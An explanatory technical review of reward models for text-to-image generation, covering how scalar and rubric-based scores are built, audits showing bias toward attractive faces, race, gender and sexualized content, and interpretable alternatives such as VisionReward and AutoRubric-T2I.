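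The judge in these comparisons was also a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the results depended on the choice of judge. The developers ran the same training procedure with PickScore, which learned from Pick-a-Pic's 583,747 pairs, about a tenth as many as the full Arena model used. With Gemini as judge, the generator trained with the Arena reward won 64.2% of its comparisons, and the one trained with PickScore won 58.1%. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the order was reversed, with 56.1% for the Arena reward and 61.1% for PickScore.

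## What a single learned score measures

A scalar reward model's score depends on the votes it was trained on and on the network the developers started from, which had already learned a lot about pictures. A fault in the score can come from either source.

### From a picture and a prompt to one number

Every scalar reward model encodes the prompt and the picture as lists of numbers, combines them, and reduces the result to a single score. The designs differ mainly in how early they combine the two.

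In PickScore and HPSv2 they meet at the very end. Both models start from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, which has one encoder for text and another for images. Each encoder outputs a vector, and pretraining makes the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector $e_c$ and the picture's vector $e_x$, usually multiplied by a constant $k$:

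$$r(c,x) = k\,\frac{e_c \cdot e_x}{\lVert e_c\rVert\,\lVert e_x\rVert}$$

Preference training adjusts the encoders until winning pictures tend to score higher than losing ones. The image encoder summarizes the picture without access to the prompt, so it can't check for a fourth apple when the prompt asks for four. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this design limits compositional reasoning, and that PickScore therefore mainly captures aesthetic appeal.

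ImageReward starts from BLIP, whose text encoder can attend to regions of the image while it processes the prompt. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that passes pieces of the image and words of the prompt through the same layers.

The Arena model uses a still larger vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B. As *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* explains, the developers add a special marker at the end of the input and take the network's internal vector $h$ at that position. The score is

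$$r(c,x) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. During training they also randomly vary each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation and add a little noise, so that the score depends less on such low-level properties. Because the last step is linear, anyone with the weights can write the score as an exact sum of thousands of terms. It still isn't a traceable score in the sense used here, because the terms have no names. A single entry of $h$ may respond to lighting, faces and several other things at once.

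Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, start from an image generator instead, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their model works as follows:

1. It compresses the picture into the generator's own format and mixes in a tiny amount of noise (a weight of 0.005), because the generator is used to noisy inputs.
2. It encodes the prompt with the generator's text encoders and passes prompt and picture together through the generator's 38 layers.
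3. At four of those layers, it averages the internal vectors over all positions in the picture. Each average has 2,432 entries, which makes 9,728 numbers in total.
4. A small network turns these numbers into one score.

The averaging in the third step discards information about what each part of the picture contributed. In exchange, the model can score a compressed picture without first expanding it into pixels. Scoring takes 54 milliseconds, compared with 89 for HPSv3.

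Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward on the same data mixture as HPSv3 and report that it is more accurate on all four test sets. Three of the gaps are under one percentage point: 67.0% against 66.8% on ImageReward's test set, 85.6% against 85.4% on HPDv2's, and 77.6% against 76.9% on HPDv3's. The fourth, 66.7% against 65.1% on Pick-a-Pic's, relies on Yang and colleagues' own re-evaluation of HPSv3, for which Ma and colleagues had reported 72.8%. Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer either a generator or a vision-language model as a starting point.

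### What the number leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues showed that predicted preferences stay the same if a quantity $g(c)$ that depends only on the prompt is added to every score. The Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other, so $g(c)$ cancels. Votes between pictures for the same prompt therefore cannot determine $g(c)$, however many are collected. Its value for each prompt depends instead on the starting network and incidental details of training.

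A constant added to every score for a prompt is harmless when the model compares pictures for that prompt, as in best-of-$n$ selection or group-based reinforcement learning. It matters when a developer filters a training set by keeping every picture that scores above 1.0. If the model adds 0.5 to the scores for every portrait prompt, the filter will let through worse portraits than landscapes. Comparing the average scores of two generators is safer if both draw pictures for the same list of prompts, because the constants add the same amount to both averages and cancel.

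The constants also complicate the test by Su and colleagues, which compares the scores of correct and incorrect descriptions of one picture. The two scores belong to different prompts, so their difference includes $g(c_{\text{correct}}) - g(c_{\text{incorrect}})$. Suppose a picture shows three apples and matching the number adds 0.4 to the score, but the constant for "four apples" is 0.6 higher than the constant for "three apples". The model then fails the test by 0.2, even though it would rank pictures correctly under either prompt. With large constants, the same description would score higher whichever picture was shown, so accuracy would be near 50% if each description were correct equally often. A score that didn't depend on number at all would give the same result. Separating the two explanations requires holding the prompt fixed and changing the picture.

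The scale of the scores also varies between models. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) scored two generated portraits with four reward models. The more attractive face received 0.79 from ImageReward and the other 0.51. The scores were 20.52 and 20.03 from PickScore, 0.30 and 0.26 from HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2), and 9.23 and 7.55 from MPS, another model trained on human preferences. These gaps can't be compared without the multiplier that each model used in training, so MPS's gap of 1.68 doesn't necessarily indicate a stronger preference than HPSv2.1's gap of 0.04.

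Even under one prompt, two pictures can get the same score for opposite reasons. For example, a model's score for "four red apples on a wooden table" might be the sum of one value for matching the prompt and another for looks. A dull snapshot of exactly four apples gets 0.9 for the match and 0.2 for looks, while a beautiful picture of three apples gets 0.2 and 0.9. Both score 1.1, so the model predicts that people will be evenly split over which they prefer.

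If these two apple pictures are in a training group with two failures that score 0.3 and −0.1, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Both apple pictures then get an advantage of 0.96, so reinforcement learning favors the dull, accurate picture and the beautiful, inaccurate one equally. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell that this is happening. A real network doesn't contain such a simple sum, so finding the reasons behind a score takes experiments on the model.

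### Changing one thing in the picture

The simplest experiments work like the test with the fourth apple, and an auditor can run them without the model's weights. Mannering and colleagues ran a large one using 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes such as "young", "wearing hat" and "attractive". A separate network, a diffusion autoencoder, strengthened or weakened one attribute at a time, at four random strengths per photograph, which gave 100 × 40 × 4 = 16,000 edited faces. Each reward model scored all of them under the caption "a photo of a face", so the prompt constant was the same throughout. The researchers then correlated the strength of each edit with the score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in a perfectly straight line as the edit gets stronger, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

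The original CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics, a predictor of how good a picture looks, served as controls because neither was trained on human preference data.

| Scorer | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with pointy nose |
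| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP (control) | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

The four models at the top clearly differ from the controls, but ImageReward may not. The fifth-strongest correlation for LAION-Aesthetics is 0.31 in magnitude, so that model's correlation with "attractive" could be as high as ImageReward's. LAION-Aesthetics is also an imperfect control because its developers trained it on people's ratings of pictures, so it learned from human taste, though not from choices between two generated images for a prompt.

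Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the editing network may change more than the attribute they name. If making a face more attractive also made the picture sharper, a model that accurately measured image quality would give it a higher score too. They therefore also tested unedited photographs, mainly with HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models trained partly on real images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness both on CelebA-HQ and on a second collection in which people had rated faces from 1 to 5, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. In a regression on all the CelebA-HQ attributes, with a penalty that gradually removed the weaker predictors, "attractive" remained much longer than any other attribute. Real photographs have a different weakness, since attractive celebrities may have better photographers. But the two problems are unrelated,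 so it would be a coincidence if they produced the same pattern.

When a language model's description of each face was used as the caption, the correlation with attractiveness usually fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. For the other models it persisted under all four captioning methods, including an empty caption.

The same method can test for race and gender. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used three collections of matched images, in which the people differ in race or gender and as little else as possible. For each reward model and prompt they fitted

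$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

where $s$ is the score after rescaling to a mean of zero and a variance of one. If the score reflected only image quality, the last three coefficients should be close to zero. In fact, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, across all three collections. They did so under unflattering prompts such as "dishonest" as well, so the higher score does not mean that the model associates White people with good qualities. VQAScore, which measures how probable a vision-language model finds it that a picture shows the text, behaved differently. It ranked White people highest under positive prompts and much lower under negative ones.

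Gender affected scores most when the prompt named an occupation. On average across the reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations. Images of men generally scored higher for jobs held mostly by men in US labour statistics, and images of women for jobs held mostly by women. Men also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but women did not score higher for mostly male jobs. The gaps were smaller when the images showed uniforms and workplaces, which suggests that the models rely more on demographics when an image contains little other evidence of the job. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that the matched images sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so these differences may explain some of the measured gap.

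Detail is harder to isolate, because a picture with more detail usually differs in many other ways. Ba, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that reward models score richly detailed images too low. They had a language model expand prompts from Pick-a-Pic and gave the expanded prompts to recent image generators. They then measured how often existing scorers ranked the resulting picture above the one the Pick-a-Pic user had preferred. The rates were 52.8% for CLIP, 58.0% for ImageReward, 71.6% for HPSv2 and 75.4% for PickScore.

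In these figures, the detailed picture counts as better by definition. Nobody voted on these pairs, and a picture made from an expanded prompt may contain things the user never asked for and wouldn't want. Ba and colleagues' own scorers reach 100%, far above human agreement rates in this field. Those scorers were trained on groups of images built the same way, so they may just be recognizing the output of newer generators.

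A second comparison by Ba and colleagues used one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with and without expanded prompts. The detailed images scored lower on average with CLIP (0.326 against 0.340) and ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955), but PickScore fell only from 22.034 to 22.012. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 0.022 lowers the predicted chance that the detailed image is preferred from 50% to about 49.5%. The penalty for detail therefore seems real for CLIP but is close to zero for PickScore.

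### Letting the score choose the picture

A correlation measured on existing images can understate a score's effect on images optimized for it, because an optimizer favors whatever raises the score most. ReNO, which improves one image at a time, offers a quick way to check this. It keeps the generator's weights fixed and follows the reward's gradient to adjust the random noise the image starts from.

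Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO for 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Across 5,000 faces generated with PixArt-α, average attractiveness, which a separate network estimated on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348. Prompt constants can't explain this result, because the prompt never changed. HPSv2.1 scores an attractive face higher than an unattractive one even when the prompt asks for an unattractive face.

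Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test whether optimization changes the apparent race of the person in an image. For a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they first searched for starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, such as an Asian woman. They then optimized the noise for each reward and classified the person before and after. Of the images not initially classified as showing a White person, 89.2% were after optimization with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

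The generator might be responsible for some of this, because the search had found unusual noise and any disturbance could send the picture back to the generator's default doctor. But the procedure was the same for all three rewards, so the generator alone can't explain why HPSv2 converted more than twice as many images as CLIP. The researchers also ran the optimization in reverse to lower the reward, and the images mostly kept their original race. A general drift towards the default would have appeared there too.

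The classifier is a weaker point. It compares CLIP's vector for each image with average vectors for portraits of people who had stated their race. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so anything that causes errors in CLIP's image encoder, such as brighter lighting on a face, could affect both the reward and the classifier. Human judges could have checked a sample of the classifications.

With PickScore as the reward, the most conspicuous change was an increase in sexual content. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a cellphone. Optimization raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work by an average of 19 percentage points when the prompt mentioned a woman and by 7 points when it mentioned a man.

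### Copied from the raters or added by the model

A model that reproduces its raters' bias is doing what its developers trained it to do, and the remedy is to collect different votes. If the model adds a fault its raters don't have, more votes of the same kind may not help.

There is direct evidence that people share the bias toward attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the two photographs removes most differences in how well the picture was made. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether asked about image fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was larger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces,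 so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

The bias affected the rankings in a simulated leaderboard built from these votes. Attractive generated faces led less attractive real photographs by about 124 points on the Elo scale used for chess, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of the time. When the real faces were slightly more attractive, they led by about 12 points.

The scores of HPSv2.1 and the other models therefore probably reflect a real human tendency. Preference training seems to have introduced it into the models, since PickScore and HPSv2.1 were both fine-tuned from CLIP, and "attractive" isn't among CLIP's strongest correlations. Even the "unattractive face" result has a precedent in HPDv2's annotation rules, which required labelers to put appeal ahead of the prompt.

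It is unknown whether the models exaggerate. The 47 participants did not label any of the training sets, and they judged unedited photographs and generated faces, while the models' largest correlations come from edited faces. Measuring exaggeration would require showing the same edited faces to people and to the model and comparing the effect sizes.

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's bias may be weaker because its annotators ranked images for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste. But ImageReward also starts from BLIP, while PickScore and HPSv2.1 start from CLIP, so the annotators' instructions may not be the only cause.

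They also show how to remove the bias from a finished model. With $S$ for the original score and $A$ for the estimated attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the two coefficients so that $\hat S$ stays close to $S$ while carrying as little information about $A$ as possible. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Anyone can compute how much of a score the correction removed and see why. However, $A$ comes from another neural network, which agrees with human labels of "attractive" 81% of the time.

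Whether to apply the correction depends on what the score is for. If people choose the more attractive face, the corrected score will predict their votes less well, but it should better measure how well the picture is made.

The origin of the racial and gender gaps is much less clear, because Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test raters. The rise from 36.2% with CLIP to 89.2% with HPSv2 suggests that preference training strengthened a tendency already present in CLIP. Voters might have had a racial preference, or they might have favoured something that correlates with race in generated pictures, such as lighting. The occupational pattern seems more likely to come from pretraining, since captioned pictures from the web would reflect who holds which job. The votes are a more likely source of PickScore's sexualized images. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts and chose the images they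 preferred, and an earlier audit cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

Ba and colleagues blame pretraining for the low scores of detailed images. They divide the information in a picture $v$ into a part it shares with the text $t$ and a part that the text doesn't mention, $I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)$, and approximate CLIP's score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

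If the text contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them plus 5 others, the score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9} \approx 0.67$. With 12 others, the score falls to $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.5$, although the second picture matches the prompt just as well. Ba and colleagues assert this formula without deriving it, and CLIP's vectors don't literally measure information. It is still plausible, as the formula suggests, that a fixed-length vector has less room for the requested content when it has to represent more unrequested content.

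CLIP ranked the detailed picture first 52.8% of the time, while PickScore, which learned from people's votes, did so 75.4% of the time. These results support the paper's account of the fault's origin. On this point, preference training reduced a fault that CLIP, the starting network, already had.

Preference training can also damage a good starting network. HPSv3 averaged 76.5% on Su and colleagues' tests of visual understanding, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the network it was built from, averaged 89.4%. Raters can count apples, so they are unlikely to be the source of a model's inability to count them. Part of the loss may come from how the two models were scored, however. Su and colleagues scored the original network by the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether an image is a good image of the description. Unlike HPSv3's score, that probability has a meaning across prompts.

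The clearest evidence that the starting network matters comes from comparing two reward models, HPSv3 and DiT-Reward, that learned from the same mixture of preference data. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a generator against each, and both copies eventually produced bad pictures with high scores. The copy trained against HPSv3 tended to produce excessive saturation and contrast, while the copy trained against DiT-Reward tended to produce muted colours and unrequested faces. Because the training data was the same, raters' tastes alone can't account for the opposite errors in colour.

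### Looking inside the network

An auditor who tests the network from outside can find only what they think to test for. Someone with access to the weights can look for the properties the network represents.

One approach is to train a small predictor, called a probe, on the internal vectors of a single layer. Yang and colleagues did this with the frozen image generator, before training any of its layers on preferences. A probe on the first layer correctly predicted 58.7% of HPDv3's labels, and accuracy rose to 72.0% at layer 24 before declining in later layers. These results show which layers contain information useful for predicting votes, but not what that information is. The probe at layer 24 might rely on sharpness, composition or attractive faces.

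Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to supply the names. Each entry of a network's internal vector typically responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a combination of a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognizable property. In the version that *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses for language reward models,

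$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The internal vector is $h$, the features are the entries of $z$, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest of them to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

The resulting design, SARM, builds a pretrained autoencoder of this kind into the reward model, so the score depends on a small number of features. It learns from ordinary preference data, so nobody has to rate the answers on separate criteria. Suppose three features are active, with strengths 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the final layer gives them weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2. The score is then 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the second feature is the one that lowered it. If the features are named correctly, a reader can trace the score to criteria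 that the model learned itself.

A feature's name can be a poor guide to how a reward model uses it. *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a reward model from the features of an existing language model, lists the features that best separate true from false answers to a set of questions. Some clearly relate to truth, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", but "Concluding or summarizing statements" does not. *SparseRM* counts four of the top ten as directly related to correctness, so the other six have either a different meaning or no clear one. The names come from a public database of feature labels, and a label that fits most of the texts on which a feature is active may still not describe what the reward model uses it for.

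Interventions can test whether a reward model's features track what they seem to track. *SAFER* (2025) finds features in a language reward model that seem to concern safety, keeps those with the highest relevance rating, and uses them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean. If the features track safety, corrupting the data selected with them should make a retrained model less safe.

*SteerRM* (2026) constructs pairs of answers that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model is scoring, without retraining it. This is close to a test of whether an explanation of a score is faithful. If a score is high because of the formatting, suppressing the formatting features should lower it.

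All four of these studies concern language. A single keyword search of one preprint server turned up no study that applies sparse autoencoders to an image reward model, though one may exist. The method should carry over in principle, since HPSv3 and the Arena model are built on vision-language models that process pictures and words in the same layers. One could look for a feature that is active on attractive faces, suppress it, and repeat Mannering and colleagues' edits to see whether the correlation falls.

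Attribution maps, a simpler tool, use the reward's gradient to estimate how much each part of a picture affects the score, and display the result as a heat map over the image. The keyword search did not cover them, and the audits by Mannering, Abdel Magid and Ba and their colleagues rely on scores and generated images instead. A map could show that a score depends heavily on the face in a picture, but not whether the face matters because it is attractive, White or sharply focused. To find out, an auditor would still have to edit the face and score the picture again.

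## Rewards built from fixed questions and visible weights

A developer can build the score from named parts instead of experimenting on a finished network to explain its scores. An auditor can then see directly what each part contributed, provided the parts measure what their names suggest.

### One score per quality

The simplest design gives each picture several scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built MPS this way in 2024 (*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*). For each of 918,315 image pairs, three annotators rated both images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail (such as malformed hands or blurred textures) and match with the prompt, and gave each image an overall score on the same scale. They produced about 22 million scores in total.

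MPS starts from CLIP and uses one network for all four scores. Each quality has its own list of words. The list for match with the prompt is "quantity, attributes, position, number, location". The network compares the list with the prompt, hides the prompt words barely related to the list, and relates the image mainly to the remaining words. For "four red apples on a wooden table", it might keep "four" when scoring the match and "red" when scoring aesthetics.

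On 10,000 test pairs, MPS agreed with the annotators 74.2% of the time overall, 83.9% on aesthetics, 83.9% on match and 85.2% on detail. PickScore, which gives a single score for all four questions, agreed 69.5%, 71.0%, 70.9% and 56.7% of the time, respectively. Its result on detail is barely better than guessing, so a model trained on overall votes can be nearly useless for judging details such as which of two pictures has a malformed hand.

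However, MPS outputs the overall score separately, and no formula connects it to the other three. If the picture of three apples scores high for looks, low for match and high overall, a developer may guess that the looks made up for the missing apple, but can't check. Each of the four scores is also unexplained. The network hides words of the prompt but no part of the picture, so the evening light could still raise the score for match.

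Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, take the same approach with a newer vision-language model. Their LLaVA-Reward has a separate small set of added weights for each of four scores: match with the prompt, visual artifacts, safety and overall ranking. They left out written criteria because reading long instructions for every image slows scoring, which they consider impractical when training a generator.

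One variant of LLaVA-Reward gives each image two numbers instead of a single score, and prefers image $a$ to image $b$ if $a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$ is positive. Unlike ordinary scores, this rule can represent cyclic preferences, but it doesn't give an individual image a score that holds apart from comparisons with other images.

### Sixty questions about a picture

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote a list of yes/no questions about a picture and trained a vision-language model to answer them. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers, so the total can be traced to its parts. Several of these researchers had also worked on ImageReward. A revised version of the paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026.

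The questions cover composition, quality, fidelity, safety and emotion, and match with the prompt. Xu and colleagues divide these into 18 narrower topics, most of which have a ranked scale of answers. For clarity, an annotator chooses among "very clear", "clear", "ordinary", "blurry" and "completely blurry". Choosing "ordinary" settles four questions at once: the image is not very clear or even clear, but it is not blurry or completely blurry either. The trained model's answers within a topic were consistent with this order more than 97% of the time.

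The summary table in *VisionReward* gives 61 questions for images, while the list of weights has 60. The extra one is a duplicate, since "Is there lighting and shadow?" appears under two lighting topics. Video has a separate list of 64 questions.

Xu and colleagues had people annotate 48,000 images, 16,000 each from ImageReward's dataset, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2. Each source yielded about a million yes/no labels, or roughly 60 per image. Annotators needed only about 18 choices per image, because one choice on a ladder produces several labels. This still takes much more effort than picking the better of two images.

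Xu and colleagues trained the model on about 3% of those labels (97,680, covering 40,743 images). Some questions nearly always have the same answer. For example, few of the pictures are seriously harmful. A model could do well on such questions by always giving the common answer, so the researchers kept equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples for each question.

Five questions ask only whether something is present, such as a face, hands or a background. They carry no weight but switch other questions on or off, so that a landscape with no hands doesn't lose points on questions about hands. VQAScore, instead of the trained model, assesses how well the image matches the prompt.

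The score itself is simple. Write $a_i$ for the answer to question $i$, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and $w_i$ for the weight of that question:

$$r(c,x) = \sum_i w_i\,a_i(c,x)$$

Xu and colleagues found the weights by fitting a logistic regression to the differences in answers across 44,000 image pairs with human preferences (24,000 from HPDv2 and 20,000 from ImageReward's dataset). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the score restricted to a weighted sum. "Is the image not monotonous?" has a weight of 0.211, and changing the answer from no to yes raises the score by twice that, 0.422. If two images differed only in this answer, the one that isn't monotonous would have about a 60% chance of being preferred.

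Fitting the weights takes little data. The score reached 80.3% accuracy on HPDv2's test set with 500 pairs, and 81.3% with either 4,000 or 16,000. Nearly all of the effort goes into training a network to answer the questions.

### Reading the weights

Anyone can now look up what VisionReward rewards. Of the 55 questions that could carry a weight, 27 have a weight of exactly zero, including the separate questions on whether the lighting, the colours and the background are beautiful. The evening light in the apple picture therefore adds nothing directly to the score. A beautiful face adds nothing either, whereas Mannering and colleagues found that PickScore and HPSv2.1 respond strongly to attractive faces.

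A question can have zero weight even when people care about the feature, though, because the model may answer it too poorly to predict their preferences. Xu and colleagues publish the model's accuracy on each question, and it is right only 57% of the time on whether a face is beautiful, so people may well care about beautiful faces despite the zero weight. "Are the human hands essentially correct?" also has zero weight, but the model's accuracy on it is 26%, worse than a coin toss, so the weight isn't evidence that people don't mind malformed hands.

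A question can also get a weight of zero because it overlaps with another question. Whether details avoid being "very coarse" has a correlation of 0.247 with human preference, among the higher values on the list, yet its weight is zero. Whether the image avoids being "fragmented" has a correlation of 0.288 and a weight of 0.115. Images with very coarse details are probably often fragmented too, so adding the second answer to the regression improves it little.

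If two questions always receive the same answer, weights of 0.1 and 0.1 predict exactly the same choices as 0.2 and 0, or 0.5 and −0.3. The preference data provide no basis for choosing between these sets of weights, and a slightly different sample of pairs could produce a different set. This doesn't affect vote predictions, but it is a serious problem for someone trying to learn what people value, because the three sets appear to describe different tastes.

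The list with the negative weight is the most misleading, since it appears to lower a picture's score for a good quality. Xu and colleagues found that some questions got negative weights in the regression because of correlations among the answers. They reset every negative weight to zero after each pass through the data and continued fitting until the weights settled. That rules out the pair 0.5 and −0.3, but the choice between the pair 0.1 and 0.1 and the pair 0.2 and 0 is still arbitrary.

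VisionReward gives by far its largest weight, 2.354, to match with the prompt. It measures match with VQAScore, a probability, so the most influential item on its readable list is itself a single number from a neural network. The other 27 positive weights add up to 2.244. Whether match can outweigh all the other questions combined depends on how VQAScore is scaled, which Xu and colleagues don't specify. If they rescaled it to run from −1 to 1 like the other answers, a perfect match does outweigh the rest. If they left it between 0 and 1, it can move the score by at most 2.354, while the other questions can jointly move it by 4.488.

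### Rubrics learned from 256 pairs

VisionReward's questions come from its developers, who had to guess in advance what people care about. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, leave that step to a vision-language model. Their criteria are rubrics, written rules such as that a picture should include every object the prompt asks for, and the same list applies to every prompt. The procedure runs as follows:

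1. Choose 256 preference pairs from an existing dataset, either HPDv3 or Pick-a-Pic. An existing reward model estimates how far apart the two images in each pair are, and the selection favours pairs with a wide gap and prompts that differ from one another.
2. Show Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, each prompt with both images and the human choice. It explains why a person would have chosen that image, extracts general rules from the explanation, and merges rules that say much the same.
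3. Ask a second vision-language model, the judge, whether each image satisfies each rule, and record the probability it gives to the answer "yes". The standard judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, whose weights are public.
4. Fit a weight for each rule to the human choices, and keep up to 20 rules with the largest positive weights.
5. Find pairs that the weighted rules rank wrongly. Show Gemini 16 of them along with the current rules, ask what the rules missed, and add the new rules it writes to the list. Then return to step 3.

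Later rounds include more pairs in which both images scored highly, so Gemini has to look for finer distinctions. Kao and colleagues drop a pair once it has been selected four times, assuming that its label is noise or that no rule could capture it, though some of these labels may reflect an unusual taste. After ten rounds, they keep the version that did best on a separate set of pairs.

With $p_j(c,x)$ for the probability that the judge answers "yes" to rule $j$, the reward is

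$$r(c,x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,p_j(c,x)$$

For example, a reward could use three rules: the number of objects matches the prompt (weight 1.2), the lighting is attractive (0.8), and the image has no visual flaws (0.5). The plain picture of four apples gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 for these rules, and the beautiful picture of three apples gets 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7.

| Rule | Weight | Four apples, plain light | Three apples, evening light |
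|---|---|---|---|
| Number matches the prompt | 1.2 | 0.9 → 1.08 | 0.5 → 0.60 |
| Lighting is attractive | 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.48 | 0.9 → 0.72 |
| No visual flaws | 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.35 | 0.7 → 0.35 |
| Total | | 1.91 | 1.67 |

The gap is 0.24, and $\sigma(0.24) \approx 0.56$, so the plain picture has a 56% chance of winning. Unlike a scalar reward, this one can be broken down by rule. The count gave the plain picture a lead of 0.48, the lighting reduced that lead by 0.24, and the third rule made no difference. A developer can also see that a difference of 0.1 on the count offsets one of 0.15 on the lighting, and that doubling the weight on lighting would produce a tie.

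The weights come from a sparse logistic regression, which minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big[p_j(c_i,x_i^w) - p_j(c_i,x_i^l)\big]\Big)$$

The first part is a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the second is the usual preference loss over the $M = 256$ pairs. A rule that doesn't improve the predictions enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of zero, which is how the procedure reduces a long list of candidate rules to a short one. The penalty also discourages weights that cancel. For two equivalent rules, weights of 0.5 and −0.3 incur four times the penalty of 0.2 and 0. But 0.1 and 0.1 incur the same penalty as 0.2 and 0, so the choice between the two rules remains arbitrary here too.

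Kao and colleagues measured what each part of the procedure adds. They started from AutoRule, an earlier method for language models that extracts rules similarly and weights them equally, and added one part at a time. They tested on the text-to-image part of MMRB2 (Multimodal RewardBench 2), which has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs. The two columns give the accuracy of rules learned from each dataset.

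| Version | Rules from HPDv3 | Rules from Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRule | 59.1% | 56.4% |
| Sparse regression, negative weights allowed | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Positive weights only | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| Several rounds, with random pairs | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Several rounds, with misranked pairs | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| Starting pairs chosen for variety | 62.5% | 62.4% |

Learning the weights hardly improved accuracy by itself. Kao and colleagues also forbade negative weights, partly because a rule is hard to interpret if satisfying it lowers the reward, and this raised accuracy slightly. Most of the individual changes in accuracy are too small to trust, since a result on 1,000 pairs can be off by about 3 points either way. The last step's gain is also reported inconsistently for rules from HPDv3, as it is 1.2 points when calculated from the table but 2.1 in an appendix. The total improvement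 over AutoRule is more convincing for Pick-a-Pic, where it is 6 points, than for HPDv3, where it is 3.4.

### What readable criteria cost in accuracy

VisionReward loses little accuracy in exchange for a score that anyone can break into its parts. On HPDv2's test set, it agreed with people 81.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2, 79.8% for PickScore and 74.0% for ImageReward. HPSv2's lead of 1.6 points is modest, given that it was trained on HPDv2's whole training set. Xu and colleagues also tested the scorers on 500 new pairs in which SDXL had made both images. VisionReward reached 59.5% and PickScore 57.6%, a difference well within the margin of error for so few pairs. All the scorers did badly on this test, as one would expect when both images come from the same generator.

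The results for AutoRubric-T2I depend heavily on the test set. Kao and colleagues report these accuracies, among others:

| Scorer | MMRB2 | HPDv3 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 59.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing two images directly | 59.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring one image at a time | 58.0% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with rubrics from HPDv3 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 61.7% |
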